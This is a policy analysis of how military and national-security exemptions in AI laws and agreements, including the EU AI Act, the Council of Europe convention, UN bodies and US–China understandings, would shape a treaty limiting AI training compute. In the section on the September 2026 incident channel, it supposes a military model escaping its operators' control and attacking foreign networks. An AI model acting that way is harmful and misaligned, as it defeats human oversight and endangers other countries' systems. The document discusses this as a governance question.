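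In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and that it exempts technology that is already public. The reported exemptions depend on how the technology leaves China, not on whether a government or an army will use it. An export-control list does not supervise clusters inside China, so it would not change the oversight of Chinese military compute. It could hinder foreign inspections if a Chinese company needed a licence to show inspectors how a controlled cluster works.

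### The clauses side by side

The table compares these clauses with those of the EU and the United States. "Substitute oversight" means any other regime that covers the exempt work, whether or not the AI law mentions it.

| State and pattern | Trigger | Decision-maker | Substitute oversight | Effect on compute reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: purpose | Exclusively military, defence or national-security use | Regulators, then courts | Member states' own rules | Unclear for contractors' models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
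| Vietnam: purpose | Activities solely for defence, security or cipher | Not named | None in the clause | None: no such duty |
| Brazil (bill): purpose | Developed and used solely for national defence | Regulators, then courts | None in the clause | None: no such duty |
| South Korea: purpose and later decree | Solely defence or security, as a decree specifies | President, within the Act's limits | Defence law still pending | Removes safety duties tied to training compute |
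| Canada (lapsed bill): named agency | Under the direction or control of listed officials | Cabinet could extend the list | Existing intelligence reviewers | None: no such duty |
| Italy: named agency and purpose | Listed body acting for security or defence | Regulators, then courts | Further regulations for exempt bodies | Leaves the EU's duty as it was |
| United States: separate rules | Systems run by or for an agency for intelligence, military or classified work | The agency, under federal guidelines | Executive-branch supervisors | None: no general duty in force |
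| China: separate military rules | Military data and networks; services not offered to the public | Central Military Commission for the armed forces | The Commission's own rules | None: no such duty |
| Japan: silence | None | Not applicable | Defence Ministry guidelines | None: no such duty |
| United Kingdom: silence | None in an AI law | Not applicable | Defence directive; intelligence reviewers | None: no such duty |

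The common pattern is a purpose test with a word such as "solely" or "exclusively". Canada's clause instead depends on who directs the work, and China gives the military its own rule-maker. Japan and the United Kingdom have no comparable clause. The last column is the most useful for predicting a treaty, but it is nearly empty. The exemption affects a duty that depends on compute only in the EU and South Korea, and neither duty requires anyone to list chips.

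### Who may look at defence AI

None of these AI laws gives a foreign or international body access to military systems. Some states let their own independent reviewers examine secret work under older intelligence laws. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, can review anything the country's two main intelligence agencies do and the national-security work of any other department. It has a right to see almost any document except cabinet confidences. If the Communications Security Establishment trained a large model, the reviewers could ask how many chips it used, but they would have no similar right to ask about an army project unconnected with intelligence.

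In Britain, judicial commissioners must approve the intelligence agencies' use of large sets of personal data, some of which the agencies want to use to train software. The commissioners see what data goes into a model and why, which brings them closer to AI development than most regulators. But they check whether the agency is acting lawfully and have no duty to measure compute.

These bodies weaken the claim that secret AI work cannot be opened to outside examiners. Agencies have accepted reviewers who hold security clearances, work on the agency's premises and publish only what the government agrees to release. But every reviewer is a citizen of the state under review, and the states involved are allies. The review bodies of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand meet to compare methods, but even they do not inspect each other's agencies. China has no comparable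 reviewer. The PLA's auditors and discipline inspectors answer to the Central Military Commission, so an American government would have little reason to trust their report of a cluster's size.

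## How much computing the exemptions would remove

Governments own a small share of the world's AI compute, but exempting even a small share could leave enough outside a treaty to train a model it was meant to cover. One training run needs only a small fraction of a large country's chips, so this could happen even if the treaty monitored 95% of the country's compute. The exemption would remove much more if it covered all the compute a state uses rather than only what it owns, because intelligence agencies and armed forces rent much of the compute they use for AI.

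### What the ownership data show

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers compiled from public sources. Companies' share of the total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had both public and private owners. Public computing power still grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, according to Epoch AI, but private computing power grew by a factor of 2.7 a year.

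The 15% public share is probably too high. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and Pilz and colleagues think it covers government systems much better than industry ones, because governments are more open about their projects. If the dataset contained every public machine, the public share of the world total would be 1.5–3%. Disclosed public machines presumably make up between 1.5% and 15% of that total, and some of them belong to universities.

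Epoch AI's newer estimates start from chip makers' sales, so they depend less on what owners choose to publicise. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimates have no category for governments. American national laboratories fall under "Other", and "China" means companies based there, not the Chinese state. Epoch AI also attributes rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, which suits an estimate of what an owner test would exempt but gives no way to estimate what a purpose test would.

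Outside the United States, the best clue to how much computing would be exempt is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", computing projects that foreign governments back for strategic reasons. Epoch AI estimates that these projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but thinks companies own most of the machines. An exemption limited to government-owned computers would therefore cover less of this computing than the word "sovereign" suggests.

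Classified clusters are missing from all of these figures. Pilz and colleagues could not include machines that nobody had announced. Sales data would probably include those machines' chips in the world total, but under another heading. China is even harder to assess because in 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers.

### Government machines, running and planned

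Until recently, the American armed forces had little AI compute of their own that outsiders could identify. In January 2025 Roy Campbell, the Pentagon's deputy director for advanced computing, said the Pentagon lacked the in-house capacity and would have to "phone out" to private data centres (Breaking Defense, *OpenAI's $500B 'Stargate Project' could aid Pentagon's own AI efforts, official says*, 2025). Two months later, *CENTCOM Launches Pilot to Assess AI Computing Power Needs* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the command responsible for the Middle East had installed four H100s on its classified network.

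*Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (Seck, 2026) describes a machine with 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The school makes the more modest claim that the machine is the first of its model in the American military (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). A Blackwell chip performs roughly 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100, so the machine is equivalent to about 180 H100s.

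The intelligence agencies mostly rent their computing power and run their classified models primarily on Amazon's cloud, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In May 2026 they were so short of Nvidia's newest chips that the CIA and the NSA could not use the latest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request, which still needed Congress's approval. It was also moving $800 million from other budgets to get capacity sooner.

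The larger projects are mostly plans. Their sponsors state sizes in chips, gigawatts or dollars, so the last column of the table converts them very roughly into H100s. The conversion uses the ratios at Amazon's New Carlisle site, about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100.

| Project | Who owns or runs it | Stated size | Status | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, Argonne National Laboratory | Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 Blackwell chips | Announced | 25,000 |
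| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory | Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Blackwell chips | Announced | 250,000 |
| Amazon's government cloud regions | Amazon | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts | Construction due to start in 2026 | 830,000 |
| Chips for the intelligence agencies | Partly cloud companies | $9 billion | Awaiting Congress in May 2026 | 180,000 |
| "AI Arsenal" | Defense Department | $29.5 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027 | 590,000 |

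The rows may overlap, since the agencies could spend part of the $9 billion on Amazon's new capacity. The dollar figures also overstate the computing in the last two rows, because classified buildings cost more than ordinary ones.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Solstice as the largest AI supercomputer planned for the Energy Department's laboratories. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that Lux, at Oak Ridge, went live in November 2026 as the first machine of the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons plans two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

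Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, the last of which handles unclassified government work. The Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" would instead belong to the government. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the arsenal would replace "scattered clusters" of chips with hardened data centres cleared for the most sensitive intelligence. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes another request, for $4.2 billion of "sovereign" infrastructure that the government would own outright. This request may be part of the same plan.

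Congress may not pay for the Arsenal. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its 2027 budget, apparently including the Arsenal's funding, to come through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in each chamber. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reports that none of the three defence committees that had published bills by August 2026 included the $350 billion. Republicans were working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly for munitions.

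### How long an exempt cluster would need

Suppose a treaty exempts a cluster of 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, almost exactly the speed of an H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Pilz and colleagues assume they achieve 40% of their rated speed, compared with the 50% assumed for the earlier examples.

1. The cluster performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁸ operations a second.
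2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so it performs about 3.5×10²³ operations a day.
3. It reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 29 days.
4. It reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American and Korean texts, in about 289 days.

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days, a tenth of the time. At New Carlisle's prices, the smaller cluster would cost around $500 million, less than the sum the White House moved between budgets for the intelligence agencies.

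The next table applies the same arithmetic to actual models. Meta disclosed the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, and the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates. The last row extrapolates from Grok 4, which appeared in July 2025. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and if that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use at least 3×10²⁷ FLOP.

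| Training run | FLOP | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10²⁵ | 58 days | 6 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8×10²⁵ | 110 days | 11 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10²⁶ | 4 years | 145 days |
| Largest runs of late 2026 (extrapolated) | 3×10²⁷ | 24 years | 2.4 years |

A 10²⁵ threshold would not constrain a government with an exempt cluster of 10,000 chips. The cluster would only marginally weaken a 10²⁶ threshold, because reaching it would take 289 days, slightly longer than the nine months after which Epoch AI thinks a training run stops being worthwhile. Its compute alone would not be enough to produce a model that rivals the best commercial ones. With 100,000 exempt chips, a government could train another Grok 4 in under five months, but it would still be well short of the likely frontier.

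These times will overstate the protection as the years pass. If the operations needed for a given ability keep falling threefold a year, then in two years a 29-day run on 10,000 chips could train a model about as capable as one that takes 9×10²⁵ FLOP today. The run would fall below a threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, whether or not the cluster was exempt. A treaty that lowered its threshold to keep pace would cover the run on a civilian cluster but not on an exempt one, so the exemption would become more valuable each year.

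Some government supercomputers are already large enough for major AI training runs. In March 2025 the largest known public system was El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear-weapons laboratory, with 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, then the leading company system. At 40% utilization, El Capitan could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week. It was built mainly for simulations, so it might train models less efficiently, but even at a quarter of that utilization it would need less than a month.

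Most military compute will probably run models that companies have already trained. When the CIA and the NSA were short of chips, they wanted them to use ChatGPT, not to build a competitor. That makes a secret training run less likely, though the same chips could also train models.

### The same chips under two tests

No government publishes the numbers needed to compare the tests, so the table uses an invented country with a million H100 chips. Its defence and intelligence agencies own 20,000, its civilian state laboratories 130,000 and companies 850,000. The agencies use their own chips only for defence and rent more from the companies as needed. The last column assumes that the exempt chips are linked well enough to work on one training run.

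| Company chips leased for defence | Exempt under an owner test limited to the agencies | Exempt under a purpose test | Time for the purpose-test stock to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 (2%) | 20,000 (2%) | 145 days |
| 50,000 | 20,000 (2%) | 70,000 (7%) | 41 days |
| 200,000 | 20,000 (2%) | 220,000 (22%) | 13 days |

Under the owner test, the number of exempt chips stays the same until the agencies buy more. Under the purpose test, every new lease enlarges the exemption, and the treaty partner cannot control the number of leases, nor does the clause limit it. But a clause that exempted everything "owned by the state" would also exempt the civilian laboratories' chips, for a total of 150,000. The purpose test would exempt fewer than that until the agencies had leased 130,000.

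Even the 2% exemption allows a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five months. If a treaty is meant to prevent any run of that size, moving from a purpose test to an owner test delays such a run and makes the limit more predictable, but doesn't prevent one. A fixed 2% exemption would be tolerable in a treaty meant to show each side roughly how much compute the other has, but an open-ended 22% exemption probably would not be.

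In the United States, the choice of exemption test matters most for Amazon's government regions. Amazon owns the machines, so an owner test confined to government property would leave all 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity under the treaty. A purpose test would remove almost all of the Secret and Top Secret regions and any part of GovCloud that serves defence. If all the new capacity went to defence work and could operate as one cluster, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 17 days. However, the capacity will be spread over regions at different classification levels, so no single run could use all of it.

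The government can also change how much compute is exempt by changing how it buys it. If Congress funded the "AI Arsenal", perhaps 590,000 H100s' worth of compute would become exempt under an owner test as well. If the Navy's machine is anywhere near the largest the Pentagon now owns, a drafter who chose an owner test because the Pentagon owns so little today would then have underestimated the exemption by a factor of thousands.

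Governments can add computing faster by leasing it than by building data centres, but security requirements limit this. Classified clouds need physically separate data centres with stricter security, and companies cannot quickly convert ordinary ones. A ministry could lease a commercial cluster next week for unclassified logistics work, but moving a secret training run there would take longer or risk exposing it. The incentive to lease is also growing. NSPM-11 directs security agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

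Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a ministry could lease a great deal of it without displacing a leading laboratory. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Under a purpose test, a ministry could therefore lease a tenth of such a cluster and carry out a frontier training run there while inspectors monitored the other nine-tenths.

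Neither test works well for commercial data centres on military land. In November 2026 the US Army offered companies long leases at nine bases to build such data centres and their power stations (Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). An owner test based on who owns the chips would not exempt these sites, but one based on who owns the land would, even if they served only shops and hospitals. A purpose test gives the right answer in principle, but an inspector would need access to an Army base to apply it.

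### Counted, estimated and unknown figures

Most of these numbers are estimates, including the shares owned by companies and governments, the training compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4, and every conversion into H100s. The conversions from dollars and gigawatts could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Officials gave the number of chips in the Navy's machine, and the Argonne figures are the numbers of chips the laboratory plans to install.

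The public does not know how many AI chips run on classified American networks, how much of Amazon's government capacity serves defence customers, or how much compute the PLA owns or rents. Any precise percentage for the exempt share of either country's compute is therefore a guess.

Rival governments probably know more. In the notes to its draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI judges that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. So a rival could probably locate an exempt cluster big enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and estimate its capacity from the electricity it uses. Without access, the rival would struggle to tell whether the cluster was used that month to train a new model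 or to answer analysts' questions.

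## AI agreements made so far

If governments carry their domestic exemptions into treaties, their existing AI agreements should contain similar ones, and the general agreements do. The only binding treaty on AI excludes national security and defence, and the United Nations limits its new AI bodies to non-military matters. But the United States and China, whose computing matters most, have discussed military AI with each other and agreed on some principles for it. None of these agreements gives one state a right to check another's machines, so they are better evidence of what governments will discuss than of what they would let inspectors see.

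### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI activities by public authorities, and by companies acting on their behalf, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from a system's design to its retirement. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the Convention's obligations or take other suitable measures.

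Article 3, the scope clause, has three exclusions that bear on military computing:

- Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The clause adds "the understanding" that these activities are consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.
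- Article 3(3) leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence do not fall within the Convention's scope.

Article 3(2) exempts activities based on their purpose, and its wording is looser than that of the EU's AI Act. The Act excludes only systems used "exclusively" for purposes such as national security, whereas under the Convention an activity need only be "related" to national security. The Convention's explanatory report narrows this somewhat. It says the Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and still covers dual-use systems with respect to their other purposes. Like the EU's exclusion, the exemption applies whatever type of entity does the work, so it extends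 to contractors.

The exemption in Article 3(2) is also optional, so a state may still apply the Convention to its intelligence services. States have no such choice for defence under Article 3(4).

In practice, Article 3(2) comes close to being a self-judging clause, although its text does not make a government's opinion decisive. The Convention has no court of its own. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a Conference of the Parties meets periodically to consult. A state that thought another party was applying the national-security exemption too broadly could raise the matter at the Conference, but could not get a binding ruling under the Convention.

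#### What the condition adds

The condition about international law is the most unusual part of the clause, since the domestic exemptions in Vietnam and South Korea contain nothing like it. Under the strict reading in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), states must "in any case" conduct their national-security activities consistently with human rights law. But the condition refers only to law that already applies to the state, so a government that accepts it takes on no new duty.

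The condition's value therefore depends on who enforces the existing law. If Norway's intelligence service used a model to sort intercepted messages, the AI convention would not require Norway to assess the model's risks or tell anyone about it. But Norway is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so a person whose messages the service read could eventually bring a case to the Court in Strasbourg. In May 2021 the Court held that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have also signed the AI convention, but the Court has no jurisdiction over them.

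This is a precedent for foreign judges reviewing secret work, and European governments have tolerated it for decades. But it is a poor model for inspecting compute, because the Court acts after somebody complains, works from documents and arguments, and decides whether an interference with rights was lawful. A treaty body would need to know how many chips a building holds before anybody complains.

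#### The exclusion of defence

Article 3(4), the defence exemption in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, reveals almost nothing about governments' views on AI. The organisation's 1949 Statute excludes national defence from its scope, so the drafters could not have covered armies without taking the project to another organisation, even if every delegation had wanted to. A count of treaties that exempt military AI should therefore include this one for national security, where the negotiators had a choice, but not for defence.

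The Convention would not have reached military training runs in any case. If a defence ministry trained a model on the cluster of 20,000 H100s used in earlier examples, Article 3(4) would exclude the run as defence work. Article 3(2) would excuse the run if an intelligence service had ordered it, and Article 3(3) would exclude most of it as development even if a civilian body such as a hospital had ordered it. The national-security exemption removes duties on rights, transparency and risk assessment, but none on compute, because no article requires anybody to register chips or report the size of a training run.

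### Who wanted the exemption

The Convention's negotiating record is much thinner than the AI Act's, where leaked minutes name France and eight other governments. A Council of Europe committee wrote the Convention between June 2022 and March 2024, with observers and the EU taking part. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available papers and found that those from the ten plenary sessions give no insight into individual states' positions. The drafting group met in confidence and also held informal meetings on the disputed points from June to December 2023. The main exception is a compilation, published by the campaign group Statewatch, of some states' comments on the first draft.

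The public record therefore does not show which government first asked for Article 3(2). Most of the governments that defended the AI Act's exclusion were also members of the Council of Europe and had the same reasons to want one in the Convention. The EU had a further reason, because the Commission was negotiating the Convention while the Act was still going through the legislature, and a treaty that covered intelligence services would have gone further than the EU's own law. European support for the exemption is likely, but this is an inference from motive.

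The draft that the committee published in December 2023 still contained alternative versions of the scope article. Early in 2024, civil-society groups and academics wrote open letters urging the negotiators to treat companies like public bodies and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The committee finished in March with both exemptions in the text and a weaker rule for companies than for public bodies. In April the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, called for fuller coverage of the private sector in its opinion. The ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May with both exemptions and the weaker rule for companies still in place.

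The final clause includes a condition that makes it milder than a blanket exemption, but it still releases a state from every duty in the Convention. Stoyanova concludes that protection weakened during the negotiations, particularly when the drafters decided to regulate private actors only indirectly.

The governments chose a light form of treaty before they argued about scope. A feasibility study in December 2020 compared an ordinary convention, which sets concrete obligations, with a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them. According to Stoyanova, the study gave three reasons in favor of a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

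The Convention's combination of light duties and a security exemption supports two different predictions. One is that governments will treat the exemption as a fixed limit. They insisted on it even though the treaty included no inspectors, registers or penalties, and if they would not accept broad principles for their intelligence services, they are unlikely to accept cameras. The other is that governments might give up the exemption if they got something in return. A human-rights treaty, like a domestic law, does not let them see a rival's machines, so they lost nothing by insisting on the exemption. Their insistence is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if keeping the exemption meant giving something up. The second prediction fits the bargain better, but the Convention does show that negotiators start by excluding national security when nobody offers them anything for including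 it.

### How the AI Act's exclusion entered the EU's decision

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the Convention, which would bind the EU to it. The proposal contains the most direct link yet between a domestic exemption and a treaty. The Commission argues that the EU has the power to conclude the Convention because the AI Act covers the Convention's material scope, "including in relation to the exemption" for research, national security and military activities.

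The argument relies on the rule that the EU can conclude an agreement without its member states where EU rules already cover the same area to a large extent. The AI Act has detailed rules on most of what the Convention requires. Because their exclusions match, the Convention does not cover any field that the Act leaves out. The EU can therefore use Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the power to regulate the internal market, which is also the Act's main legal basis.

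The two exemptions match slightly less closely than the proposal suggests, because the Convention exempts some work on dual-use systems that the Act still covers. This causes no legal problem for the EU, since a party may do more than the Convention requires.

A compute treaty that covered military clusters, by contrast, would extend into the field that the Act excludes, so the Commission could not argue that EU law already covered the subject. This is a second reason, besides Article 4(2), why each member state would have to sign for itself, and ratification would probably take longer as a result.

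#### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention's first-day signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the signatories were eleven Council of Europe member states, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel. China had not signed. No state had ratified the Convention, so it was not in force.

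The Convention will enter into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. If the EU concludes the Convention without its member states, the three will probably have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Norway or the United Kingdom. To conclude it, the EU needs the European Parliament's consent and a qualified majority of its member governments.

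The security exemption may have been necessary to get these signatures, but it was not enough to produce quick ratification. This suggests that a security exemption alone may not make a treaty easy to join.

### The United Nations' civilian and military tracks

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain.

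The phrase came from earlier resolutions. The Assembly adopted an American-led text on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July 2024, both without a vote. Each defines its subject as AI in the non-military domain. The United States and China, the two states that matter most to a compute treaty, have therefore each led a text that excludes military AI and accepted the other's.

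The General Assembly's exclusion of military AI is stronger evidence of what a treaty would exempt than the Council of Europe's exclusion of defence, because the United Nations has no rule against discussing armies. But the exclusion partly reflects how the General Assembly divides its work. A separate committee handles disarmament and international security, and diplomats who wanted all 193 members to agree had good reason to keep the subject out of a text on development. The exclusion is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, because limiting a text to "non-military" AI excludes less than a national-security exemption would. A civilian agency that trains a model to read intercepted messages is not obviously part of the military domain.

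Neither body can demand information from a government. The panel may study how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing, and its members would learn something about military capacity from the totals, but they have no right to ask who uses the chips. If negotiators later wanted the panel to help check a purpose-blind treaty, the General Assembly would have to give the panel a new mandate, and it would be easier to set up a separate inspectorate.

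#### REAIM and the resolutions on military AI

Governments discuss military AI in other forums. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, participants including the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of about 85 states present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

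The same two organisers brought the subject to the UN General Assembly. In a December 2024 resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In a later resolution, it arranged informal talks in Geneva.

Most of the world's governments have voted to discuss military AI, which weakens the claim that they refuse to put it on an international agenda. But these texts concern the use of AI in war, such as legal review of weapons, training of commanders and human responsibility. None of them binds states, requires them to declare their systems or provides for inspections. The trend in REAIM is also discouraging, because the number of endorsements fell and the two leading powers dropped out as the documents became more specific. Some of that decline reflects a change of American administration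 rather than the subject itself.

### What the United States and China have said to each other

In November 2024, two months after China refused to endorse the Seoul document, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed one of the same points, the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China had already published a position paper on military AI in 2021, which warned that the technology could cause strategic miscalculation and upset the global balance. Both governments were thus willing to raise the subject of military AI.

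The nuclear statement is only a sentence in the record of a meeting. It commits each leader to keep a person in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither had proposed to give to a machine. It does not limit AI in the warning systems and analysis that inform that person, the uses that worry Lonergan most.

#### The incident channel of September 2026

The next agreement, between the United States and China, was about communication. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, saying it aimed to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The governments then announced the channel and the dialogue separately. *U.S. And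 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical apart from their names for the technology.

Neither announcement specifies whether military incidents are covered. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear how serious an incident would have to be to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If a model in a People's Liberation Army data centre escaped its operators' control and began attacking foreign networks, the wording would allow Beijing either to call Washington or to declare the matter a military secret and stay silent.

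The choice of negotiators suggests that the military cases are not the main concern. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Wu reports that, at the same summit, the governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A treaty that covered military clusters would need to bring the trade negotiators and the militaries together, and in China it would also need the Central Military Commission's approval.

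#### The understanding of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent described their understanding in more than one way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One version was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another was that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

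Suppose an officer orders an air campaign and an AI system then picks the targets and assigns the aircraft. This would satisfy the second, narrower version, because a human launched the operation. The first version would require a person to take part in each of the system's decisions, which few armed forces would accept for a missile-defence battery that has seconds to react. Bessent also spoke of AI not being "autonomous for major military actions", which is closer to the narrower version. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

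The understanding still goes further than the nuclear statement because it covers conventional war. The United States and China each keep military AI out of their civilian rules, yet their presidents have discussed limits on how their own armed forces use it. Exempting a subject at home evidently does not stop a government from bargaining over it with a rival, contrary to the simplest prediction from domestic law.

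The understanding on human involvement is limited evidence of wider agreement on AI. At the same talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents as a rejection of global rules. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent abroad. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the understanding. That may be true because the understanding does not cover the number of chips either side has or the models it trains.

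#### Whether anyone can check

None of the published terms provides for verification. Lonergan says explicitly that the September dialogue and channel have no verification or enforcement, and therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The November understanding came two weeks after that article, and Bessent's account of it mentions no means of verification. The table lists these statements alongside the wider agreements.

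| Agreement | Legal force | Military and national-security AI | Means of checking a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding once in force | Defence outside; national security optional | Domestic oversight bodies; consultation among parties |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | UN mandate; no duties on states to disclose | Military domain outside | None |
| REAIM documents (2023–2026) | Non-binding | The whole subject | None |
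| US–China nuclear statement (2024) | Political statement | Decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | Political commitment | Not specified | None |
| US–China understanding (November 2026) | Political statement | Human involvement in military decisions | None announced |

Secrecy is only one reason the right-hand column is empty. Some of these promises would be very hard to check even between governments that trusted each other. To confirm that a human takes part in decisions to strike, an inspector would have to see command software, operating procedures and probably a live exercise, and an army could change the software the day after the visit. A promise about compute would be easier to check because an army cannot remove a large cluster with a software update. The lack of verification for rules about human control is therefore not good evidence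 that the same governments would refuse to verify chip counts.

There is also no evidence that they would accept it. No American or Chinese announcement mentions declaring data centres, reporting training runs or admitting inspectors, for either civilian or military compute. The incident channel comes closest, because a government that reports an accident in one of its own models reveals that the model exists and roughly what it can do. If the United States and China agree on which incidents they must report, the first real sign of how either would treat a military cluster will be whether the list covers military systems. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

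## Arms control and other treaties as a test

If domestic exemptions predict treaty exemptions, a treaty should exempt the armed forces wherever domestic law does. Treaties on older technologies are a better test of this than AI agreements, because foreign inspectors have visited military sites under some of them. The prediction holds for civil aviation and American nuclear facilities, but it fails for chemical weapons and long-range nuclear missiles, where the United States agreed to inspections of military sites that its own laws shielded from civilian rules.

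The domestic rules compared here are American because the United States helped negotiate all of these treaties, and using one country's law makes the other differences between them easier to see.

### Treaties that left the armed forces outside

#### State aircraft

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1944), known as the Chicago Convention, is the basic treaty on international civil aviation. Article 3 limits it to civil aircraft and excludes state aircraft, which it treats as including aircraft "used in military, customs and police services". The test is the aircraft's purpose, so a state-owned airline's passenger jets are civil aircraft, while a plane that an air force leases to carry troops can count as a state aircraft.

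American law already made a similar distinction. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 exempted "public aircraft", those used exclusively in government service, from the certification rules for civil aircraft. The resemblance does not prove that domestic law shaped the treaty, because an earlier aviation treaty, signed in Paris in 1919, had already set military aircraft apart. Legislators and diplomats were probably working from the same idea.

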